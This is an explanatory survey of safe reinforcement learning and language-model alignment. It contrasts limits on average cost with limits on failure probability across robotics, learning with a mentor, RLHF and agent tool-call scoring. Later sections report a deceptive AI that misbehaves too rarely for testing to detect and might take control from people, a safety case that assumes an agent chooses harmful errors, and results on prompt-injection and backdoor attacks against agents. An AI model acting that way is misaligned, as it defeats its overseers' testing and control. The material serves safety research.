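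They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. A script labelled a run unsafe if it had more than 25 violations, but the agent was not given this limit or the definition of a violation. The average number of violations stayed below 25 on every task. On one task, in which a robot circles a point, the agent had a reward of 43.2 and 16.2 violations per run, compared with 46.6 and 21.5 for an agent given the true costs. The network usually attributed the unsafe label mostly to the five steps after the total passed 25, and little to stretches without violations.

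Training on each of the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks took about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs, after earlier training on an existing dataset of both safe and unsafe runs. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there would be no unsafe runs to learn from. Low and Kumar report average costs rather than the share of safe runs, so their results don't show whether the agents met the 90% target.

### Three million clean episodes

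Checking a finished policy is simpler than training it, but it can take longer. If the true failure probability is δ, then n independent episodes all succeed with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. To support the limit at 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − δ) ≈ 3/δ.

| Failure limit | Episodes needed with no failures | Time at 10 seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
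| 5% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 347 days |

Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, since an undetected failure also counts as a clean result. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure probability of 13.9%, and 50 such trials with a probability of 5.8%. The Caltech drone would have needed 59 flights without a failure to support its 5% limit.

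A policy that barely meets the limit will rarely pass such a test. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it has about a 22% chance of completing 3/δ episodes without failing. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy has to fail almost 60 times less often than the limit allows.

A test can allow some failures if it includes more episodes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that supporting a 5% limit on failure probability at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten or 2,275 with a hundred. The paper suggests adding episodes when early results look promising, but the stated confidence holds only if the tester fixes the number in advance. Suppose a tester runs 45 episodes, passes the policy if there are no failures, and otherwise continues to 77 and passes it if there is only one failure in total. A policy that fails exactly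 5% of the time then has a 14.5% chance of passing instead of 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and that their conditions resemble those in which the agent will work. *Physical AI* warns that trials on a real robot may share a set-up or an operator, so 59 flights on one afternoon may provide less information than 59 independent flights would. Changed conditions can matter even more. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of a navigating robot, counting an episode as failed if the robot missed its goal or had a total cost above 100. It failed in 2.9% of them, within the 5% limit. When they added a modest amount of random noise to its observations, it failed in 38.9%.

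Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of episodes, but testing an agent can still take more episodes than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for fewer than 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting positions at random would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

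Uesato and colleagues reduced this number by using the agent's frequent falls early in training to train a network that predicts which starting positions are dangerous. When they tested the positions it rated most dangerous, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. To estimate the overall failure probability, they tested dangerous positions more often and gave each fall there less weight, in proportion to the oversampling. They needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true value with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The approach works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training has removed the old failures and left a new kind, the network may rate the positions that cause it as safe, so the tester would try them less often.

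### Learning from near misses

An expected cost can give a much denser signal if it includes minor violations. Suppose a drone comes too close to an obstacle in 1% of flights, and 1% of those near misses end in a crash. In 10,000 flights there will be about 100 near misses, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%, but only about one crash, with a 37% chance of none. An agent that learns from near misses has about a hundred times as many events to learn from. If it halves the number of near misses and the same fraction still end in a crash, it also halves the number of crashes.

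The signal misleads when a policy changes the share of near misses that end in a crash:

| Policy | Flights with a near miss | Near misses that end in a crash | Crashes per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, close to obstacles | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Fast, further away | 1% | 1% | 10 |

A limit on near misses favours the fast policy, even though it crashes five times as often. Near misses also don't help predict crashes with a different cause, such as a battery dying in open air.

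The Caltech drone's safety cost has a similar weakness. The drone incurs a cost of almost 1 for every step it spends within 10 cm of an obstacle, but contact ends the episode and stops the cost. At 2 metres per second it crosses those 10 cm in about 5 steps, so a direct crash adds a cost of about 5, while hovering in the same zone for a second adds about 100. The task reward discourages crashing because the drone earns nothing more after the episode ends, but under the safety constraint alone, a crash counts as less harmful than hovering.

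A designer can correct this by giving crashes a high cost. If a near miss costs 1 and a crash adds 1,000, the slow policy in the table costs 4,000 per 100,000 flights and the fast one 11,000, which ranks them correctly. Crashes account for most of the fast policy's cost, so estimating that cost depends on observing crashes. In a test of 10,000 flights, the fast policy has a 37% chance of not crashing, and it would then appear to cost about half as much as the slow one.

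## An agent that asks for help: sums and products when mistakes cannot be undone

Checking a small failure probability can take millions of episodes, and an agent that learns by trial and error may fail many times along the way. A surgical robot that meets an unfamiliar kind of patient cannot run those episodes first. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that has to learn during its only run, without resets, but can ask a mentor, such as a surgeon, what to do. They judge the agent by its probability of completing the run without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

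### A product of conditional chances

At each of T steps, the agent observes an input, such as a patient's scan and vital signs. It then either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor would take. Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

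Let mₜ be the payoff at step t. By the chain rule of probability,

P(no catastrophe in T steps) = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T,

and the failure probability is 1 minus this product.

The steps don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose 10% of robots have a hidden fault that gives them a 50% chance of a catastrophe at each step, and the rest are perfectly safe. The payoff at step 1 is 95%. The chance that a robot has the fault falls to about 5.3% if it survives step 1, so the payoff at step 2 is 97.4%. The product is 92.5%, which matches the direct calculation, 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25. Squaring the first payoff would give 90.25%, which is wrong because the same hidden fault affects both steps.

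### Average loss and total loss

Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than some reference policy. Here the reference is the mentor, who need not be perfect:

regret = P(mentor avoids catastrophe) − P(agent avoids catastrophe).

Standard online learning adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, and requires only that the average regret per step approach 0 as the number of steps, T, grows. Typical algorithms have a total regret of about √T (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*). Over 10,000 steps, that is about 100 in total, or 0.01 per step.

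This is a good result for an agent that recommends films, but if the payoffs are chances of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor is perfectly safe, it means a 1% risk of catastrophe at every step. The table shows the probability of completing the run for three ways the risk per step could shrink as the horizon grows.

| Risk at each step | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.003% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
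| 1/T | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The average loss goes to 0 in every row. With a risk of 1/√T per step, it falls from 10% to 0.1%, but the total loss rises from 10 to 1,000 and the agent becomes more certain to cause a catastrophe. With a risk of 1/T, the total stays at 1, so the chance of survival is about 37% however long the run is. Only a risk of 1/T^1.5 makes the total go to 0, as Plaut and colleagues require. They also require the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to go to 0, since otherwise it could match the mentor by asking every time.

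Within one run, the total can't shrink as the steps add up, at least when no agent could be safer than the mentor. But the total can be smaller for a longer run than for a shorter one, because an agent that knows it faces a million steps can be more careful from the start than one that faces a hundred. The guarantee therefore depends on the chosen horizon, as the Mars lander's did. For agents that don't know the horizon, the 2025 paper suggests the standard trick of planning for a short run and restarting with a doubled horizon whenever the run outlasts the plan. This works when only the average matters, but it cannot make the total vanish, because the agent has already taken the risks of a short run by the time it finds out that the run is long.

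### Why an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to fail

Without further assumptions, the two demands are incompatible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to 0, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does, even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

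The proof uses a simple family of problems. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof splits the range into equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action has a risk that rises from 0 at the edges of the section to a peak in the middle. The peak is L/2 times the width of the section, where L limits how fast risk can change with the input. When the mentor answers in one section, the agent learns nothing about the others.

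Suppose L = 1, with a million steps and 10,000 sections. An agent that asks 100 questions has no answer for at least 99% of the sections, so it has to guess there. Half the guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Although the average risk per step is only about 1 in 80,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps is about four in a million.

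The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each and then always be right. With a million sections, no action would have a risk above one in two million, and even an agent that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there is always a number of sections in between that defeats the agent in a long enough run.

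### Two assumptions and an algorithm

The agent can succeed if it can transfer what it learns. One assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For inputs x and x′,

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The 2025 paper gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, so a doctor's advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a measure of distance based on size alone, and a better measure would have to treat the two spots as far apart. The agent must be able to tell how far a new input is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know L.

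The construction in the impossibility proof satisfies local generalization, so that assumption alone is not enough. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. For example, a surgeon might operate whenever some measurement exceeds a threshold. If the agent knows this rule but not the threshold, each of the surgeon's answers rules out many possible thresholds. But in the impossibility proof, the safe actions can form any pattern that coin tosses could produce, and no simple class contains all of those patterns.

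Even thresholds can be hard to learn if an adversary chooses the patients, because each new patient can fall in the shrinking range where the remaining candidates disagree. Plaut and colleagues therefore allow two kinds of problem. In one, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means no adversary can force more than a fixed number of mistakes on a good learner that sees every correct answer. In the other, the class only needs a finite VC dimension, a weaker condition that thresholds meet, but the inputs must be random enough that they can't all land in a tiny region.

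The algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. At the other steps, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. It takes the action this policy proposes if the mentor has already recommended that action for a nearby input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

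Hedge limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the check for nearby inputs limits the risk that each one adds. The regret is at most the number of wrong actions times the largest risk that any of them adds. When each input is a single number, the bounds scale as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Steps | Wrong actions | Risk added by each | Total added risk | Steps with a question |
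|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |

The agent makes more mistakes in a longer run, but it also requires a closer match before it acts alone, so each mistake adds much less risk.

Progress is far slower when the inputs are more complex. If each input consists of n numbers, the total added risk shrinks only as T to the power −1/(2n + 1). With ten numbers and a billion steps, the same formulas give a total added risk of 37%, and the agent asks for help at 61% of steps. Describing a patient would take many more than ten numbers, so the theorem shows that such an agent is possible in principle, not that a hospital could use this one. The 2025 paper acknowledges the same weakness and suggests that starting with a set of recorded decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions.

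If a single departure from the mentor's advice could be fatal, local generalization would fail. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee this while rarely asking for help, even with a class of finite VC dimension and random inputs.

### The same guarantee for a sum

Plaut and colleagues also prove that the same algorithm, with the same settings and an identical bound, makes the total loss vanish when the payoffs are added instead of multiplied. Protection against catastrophe therefore doesn't depend on multiplying the payoffs.

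The reason is a short lemma. If the agent's payoff is never higher than the mentor's, the gap between the two products is at most the gap between the two sums. For a perfectly safe mentor, this is the union bound.

When each risk is small, the sum also gives a good estimate of the product:

P(no catastrophe) ≈ e^(−total loss).

A designer who knows the total therefore knows roughly how likely the agent is to survive, and learns little more by multiplying. The standard goal restricts only the average, so it allowed the agent with a risk of 1/√T to fail.

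Multiplying payoffs does not protect against catastrophe if the objective is still an average. Barman and colleagues proved in 2023 that a learner's regret can go to 0 when its score is the geometric mean of its payoffs, the T-th root of their product over T steps. As Plaut and colleagues point out, this only makes the average chance of catastrophe per step go to 0. If an agent has a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps, its chances of avoiding catastrophe have a geometric mean of 99%, even though it is almost certain to cause one eventually.

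The choice between sum and product matters when the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor almost always causes a catastrophe, even an agent that is certain to fail has a regret close to 0 under the product, whereas the sum still shows whether the agent or the mentor takes more risk. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products, which has a similar effect to using the sum. The 2024 paper says it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

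The sum is also the better measure when permanent harms add up, for example when each of a hospital's errors injures a different patient. Plaut and colleagues interpret the sum as the "total amount of irreversible damage" rather than the chance of one catastrophic event.

### Heaven or Hell

People deploy agents to get something done, so an agent that only avoids catastrophe is of limited use. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes where the agent also has to collect reward and some mistakes make parts of the state space permanently unreachable. The agent still gets no resets, and there can be infinitely many states, so it may never see the same state twice.

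Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent first chooses between two actions, one leading to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where reward is low forever. It doesn't know which is which, and it can't undo its choice. If it ends up in Hell and the mentor goes to Heaven, its regret is T − 1, almost the largest possible, which it could have avoided by asking the mentor once.

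Some earlier work defines regret by comparing the agent's actions with the best actions in the states the agent reaches. This hides the mistake of entering Hell, because all actions there are equally bad and the agent therefore counts as performing perfectly from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor.

Their main step is the inequality

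shortfall in total reward ≤ (T + 1) × B,

where B is the algorithm's guaranteed limit on total loss in the problem of avoiding catastrophe. The factor of about T is there because the reward at each step is at most 1, so an irreversible mistake near the start can cost almost T. If the chance of such a mistake stayed at 1%, the agent could lose 1% of the available reward on average however long it ran. To make even the average shortfall in reward vanish, B has to vanish as a total.

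The proof of the inequality splits the shortfall into a part due to being in worse states than the mentor and a part due to choosing worse actions in those states. It uses the chances of moving into particular sets of states as payoffs, so nobody has to label any state as catastrophic. Since the agent never sees payoffs, a single run satisfies the guarantee for every such choice of payoffs at once. The agent therefore can't be much less likely than the mentor to end up in any given set of states, including the good ones. This result requires an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every problem that meets the assumptions, since avoiding it in one particular problem does not ensure high reward there.

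When each input is a single number, the shortfall grows as T to the power 3/4, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps that is about 32,000, or 3.2% per step, and the agent asks for help on a similar share of steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and building the finite list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation.

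The result treats safety as a means to a high total reward, which is attractive because the designer then needs only one objective. But the total counts a catastrophe only as the reward it forfeits, so a fatal error near the end of the run barely lowers it. This algorithm comes with guarantees about both total reward and survival, but the reward guarantee alone would not be enough when the reward leaves out the losses of whoever is harmed.

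### When there is no mentor

Companies may not be able to supply a human mentor for every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step the agent either abstains and earns a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy and earns a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

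An agent that always tries the policy at the first step, as standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret. This happens when very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite. A cautious agent can also do badly if every situation lies at a distance of T from the familiar one. It may miss a reward of 1 at every step if it never tries the policy, and it may lose about L × T if it tries the policy even once. Its regret can grow in proportion to T either way, so no agent can guarantee that its average regret per step approaches zero.

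Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that follows the policy only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and only where past results have not shown the policy to be harmful. The algorithm's average regret goes to 0 if the situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

However, the trusted distance increases with the horizon, so an agent with a longer run may take single actions that do more damage. By contrast, each mistake by an agent with a mentor adds less risk as the horizon grows. Without a mentor, the average loss per step can still approach zero because the total is spread over more steps, but this doesn't help an operator who would be ruined by one large loss. Abstaining also has to be safe. A robot surgeon can decline to start an operation, but stopping halfway through could harm the patient.

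### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI systems from human feedback, drew a similar distinction between average performance and rare disasters for AI alignment in general. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. In such situations, developers can keep training the system on the decisions it actually faces. The system may do badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

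His formal goal is a total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, of at most about

ρ × k × √T.

Here ρ is the largest loss that any single decision can cause if every later decision is good, and k is the number of steps before retraining can take a decision into account. If ρ is 1 unit, k is 10 and the system makes a million decisions, the formula gives 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. The formula has the same √T as standard online learning, so it protects against catastrophe no better. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, k is 1 and T is 10,000, the goal permits about 100 catastrophes. In Heaven or Hell, the first decision can lose almost T, so the permitted shortfall is larger than the total at stake.

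The formula is also a goal that has not been proved for today's systems. The usual training method provably achieves a √T bound only when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), and the loss functions of neural networks are not. Christiano still expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and argues that finding a good training objective is the harder problem.

An AI system can cause harm even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, the world can still gradually deteriorate. No single step is a catastrophe, so a limit on the probability of a catastrophic decision would not account for the damage. An accumulated cost could include it, but only if someone can recognise each small harm well enough to count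 it.

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) had already proposed that, when stakes are high, a learning algorithm should be judged separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and on its total reward if no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe here is an event that people are unwilling to allow even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Unlike Plaut's agent, the car cannot ask for help during its run, because nobody has time to review an action before the car takes it. A judge can only examine imagined runs beforehand, so an adversary searches for situations in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, and developers train the agent on whatever the adversary finds.

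In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ziegler, who led an early attempt at this at the research group Redwood Research. A language model continued short stories, and any new injury to a character stood in for a catastrophe. A second model filtered out continuations that it classified as containing a new injury. Training the filter on examples that people had written to fool it made it somewhat more robust to that kind of attack, but did not measurably reduce its failures on ordinary stories. Ziegler found the results a little disappointing because the team had hoped for much higher reliability.

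Ziegler also described how a deceptive system could exploit the gap between an average and a total by misbehaving at random, so rarely that training would probably never reveal it. If it misbehaved once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses would have a 90% chance of finding nothing, but 100 million uses after release would contain about 100 failures. If any one of them could let the system take control from people, the low average would not make the system safe.

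Another approach is to arrange the deployment so that the stakes really are low. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company could argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company is safe. The company trains the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The company aims to show that the agent gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases, which limits an average.

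A limit of this kind makes the agent safe only if the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that the agent chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible, and ask how many bad actions it would need to cause a disaster. If ε is 1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, about 10 of them can be bad, and the company has to show that 10 are not enough. The proposed agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the developers reset the data centre after perhaps 12 hours. Standard learning theory often assumes resets for mathematical convenience, but here the company would build them into the system, partly to limit how many bad actions the agent can combine.

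The company would also keep retraining the agent during deployment to stop its error rate from rising. Buhl and colleagues note that this part of the argument fails when a few errors can cause great harm, because retraining comes after the error. The company would then need evidence before deployment that the agent was not merely behaving well during training. Buhl and colleagues consider such evidence much harder to provide.

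## Language-model agents: harm added over steps and harm anywhere in a task

A language-model agent works through a chain of messages and tool calls, called a trajectory, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file and sending a payment. A designer can limit either the total harm over its steps or the chance of harm anywhere in it. Safety training for language models began with a simpler case, where the trajectory is a single response and the limit applies to an average over many prompts.

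### An average over prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harm. People ranked pairs of responses on each quality, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

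They wanted every possible response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they settled for

E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where C is the cost of a response and the average covers all prompts and responses. Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of a harmful response, but it doesn't fix that probability. Suppose 99% of responses have a cost of 0.1 and the other 1% have a cost of −20. The average is about −0.1, which meets the limit for d = 0.1, although 99% of the responses are harmful. Because costs can be negative here, the union bound no longer links the average to the failure probability.

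Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average is safe even though the second response is unsafe. They also took a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and found that training it further under that limit did not make it safer.

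The RePO method replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a very harmless response can't offset a harmful one. The model trains on helpfulness alone when its response is safe, and on helpfulness minus a weighted cost when it isn't.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
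| Llama 3.2-3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below 0, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe. The researchers calculated these figures with the same cost model they used in training, which probably makes all the trained models look safer than they are. When GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts, it rated 72% of responses as safe for the Alpaca model trained with RePO and 51% for the one trained with Safe RLHF.

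Many researchers still limit average cost because the alternative is hard to train on. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the original constraint covers every response a model could give. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rejects limits on individual responses because they make training brittle by tying it to the single worst violation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the same trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

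### Limits on the share of bad responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for high confidence that a trained model meets Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. Meeting that limit still doesn't cap the share of unsafe responses.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare a model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any percentile, but they train on a weaker constraint. It adds up the improvements over all percentiles and requires the total to reach a set level, without subtracting anything for percentiles that get worse. Suppose every response of the reference model costs 1, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 90% of cases and 50 in the rest. The improvements add up to 0.9 out of a possible 1, but the average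 cost rises from 1 to 5, so a limit on average cost set at the reference model's level would have ruled the new model out. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement at every percentile. They also offer a version that gives more weight to the costliest percentiles. The new model in this example would get no credit if all the weight were on the worst 10%.

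Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, directly limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model worse by more than a set amount. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a new task and may accidentally weaken its safety training. For each of 5,000 safety examples, they measure Δ, the increase in the model's loss on the desired safe answer. They allow at most 5% of the examples to have a Δ above 0.1. A Δ of 0.1 corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the probability of that answer.

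They prove that a limit on the average can be met despite such failures. If the average worsening is at most 0.01, just under 10% of the examples can still worsen by more than 0.1. To guarantee that no more than 5% of the examples worsen by more than 0.1, the limit on the average would have to be 0.005, with improvements counted as 0.

Their algorithm enforces this strict average. Counting the examples above a threshold gives no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp, max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), and keep its average at or below 0.05. The ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the constraint limits the average worsening to 0.005, and improvements on some examples don't offset worsening on others. They use a strict budget to limit a share, as the designers of the navigating robot did.

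In their main tests, they fine-tuned models on tasks in which half the training examples were harmful, then counted harmful responses to 700 unsafe prompts. On a film-review sentiment task, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's share of harmful responses from 35% to 55%, while their method kept it at 34%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 79% before fine-tuning, 91% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78% with their method. The constraint thus kept each model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning, which for Llama was not very safe. It also made some tasks harder to learn. On school mathematics problems, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 27% accuracy, compared with 63% after ordinary fine-tuning.

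### A budget that runs down as the model writes

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, limit the total safety cost of every response instead of the average across responses. Their system, InferenceGuard, adapts Sauté RL's method of tracking a remaining budget to text. Each response starts with a budget of 10, and every piece of text with a safety cost reduces it. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, so harmless sentences later in the response can't restore the budget.

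InferenceGuard generates several continuations at a time and keeps the best ones. A small network, trained on the language model's internal states, predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the response will be. InferenceGuard gives a very poor score to any continuation likely to use up the budget. Ji and colleagues prove that if some policy has a finite expected cost even when the penalty for running out is infinite, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1.

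The working system has a finite penalty, an imperfect predictor and a limited number of continuations to choose from. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, a total cost of 10 according to the cost model. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, all responses did. If that test covered all 3,400 prompts in the test set, it supports a failure probability below about 0.1% on similar prompts. Because failure means exceeding the budget, a response can contain some harmful text and still pass.

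### Scoring an agent's tool calls

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe TAS, a system that gives each of an agent's tool calls a safety cost, adds up the costs over the task, and checks each new step against what is left of a budget of 20.

A set of rules first assigns a risk level from the tool's name and inputs. The levels have base costs of 0.5 (low), 2 (medium), 6 (high) and 12 (critical). The rules then multiply this base by a factor for the type of operation:

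| Operation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Only reads data | 0.8 |
| Writes data | 1.3 |
| Sends data over a network | 1.8 |
| Cannot be undone | 2.2 |

A target outside the organisation multiplies the cost by another 1.8, personal data or passwords increase it further, and a tool name containing a word such as "payment" adds as much as 2. A language model also scores the call in context, and TAS combines that score with the rule-based cost.

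By the rules alone, reading an internal document has a cost of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Sending a colleague a message that contains no personal data has a cost of 6 × 1.8 = 10.8. Sending the same message outside the organisation counts as critical and has a cost of 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 39, almost twice the budget of 20. Fifty document reads would also use up the budget, so an agent could run out during a long but harmless task.

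Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action and sorts them by cost. It then averages the 11 costliest, giving the worst up to about 5% more weight than the others, so the result is nearly the same as CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes.

Suppose 6 units of the budget remain, 189 of the outcomes cost 1 and the other 11 cost 8. The average cost is 1.4, which is within the remaining budget, but the tail cost is 8, so TAS rejects the step. It returns to the state before the action, excludes that action and asks the agent for another. If the retries (three, for example) also fail, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the task. A step whose tail cost is below the remaining budget goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the task then stops.

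This check is weaker than the limit Pan and colleagues set out to enforce. That limit applies to the tail of the whole task's cost and would keep the chance of exceeding the budget below about 5%, but the system checks only the tail of the next step's cost. A step can pass even if almost 5% of its outcomes would exceed the remaining budget, and ten such steps in a row could exceed it with a probability of about 40%. The remaining budget carries over from step to step, but each step gets a new 5% allowance for exceeding it, just as the racing car gets a new failure limit each time it replans before a curve.

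### Three benchmarks and a different measure of success

The main tests used four language models, the newest being GPT-5.2. In Agent Security Bench, attackers try to make an agent misuse its tools directly through the user's message, indirectly through material the agent reads, or through a planted backdoor. The table gives averages over the four models unless it names one.

| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | TAS |
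|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, direct | Successful attacks | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect | Successful attacks | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Agent Security Bench, backdoor | Successful attacks | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Safety score (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Successful attacks | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks | 6.8% | 1.4% |

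TAS did not make the agents less useful. On Agent Security Bench, agents with TAS completed 64% of tasks when nobody attacked them, compared with 62% without the defence. TAS needed 2.3 times as much computation, mainly to sample outcomes.

When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail cost with the average cost, direct attacks succeeded in 79% of tasks, about as often as with no defence. An average is a looser test than a tail at the same budget, which may explain part of the difference, and a smaller budget might have narrowed the gap. But the looser test can't explain everything, because the agents also completed fewer tasks.

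None of these results shows whether TAS limits the tail of a summed cost, as it was designed to. An attack success rate is the share of tasks that go wrong at any point, which is a failure probability for the whole trajectory. An attack could succeed through a single action with a cost of 10.8, leaving almost half the budget of 20 unused, while a task with many harmless steps could exceed the budget. To connect the two measures, the study would have to report how many tasks exceeded the budget and in how many of those the attack succeeded.

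The study plots the costs of individual steps, and the highest costs are much lower under TAS. But TAS rejects steps using the same scorer that produced those costs, so the reduction shows that the filter works as programmed without showing that the scores track real harm. The reported error rates don't settle this either, because they don't isolate how often the scorer misjudges a step. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the "false negative rate" is identical to the attack success rate (3.93%), and the "false positive rate" (36.68%) is 100% minus the share of tasks completed.

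### Harm without a harmful step

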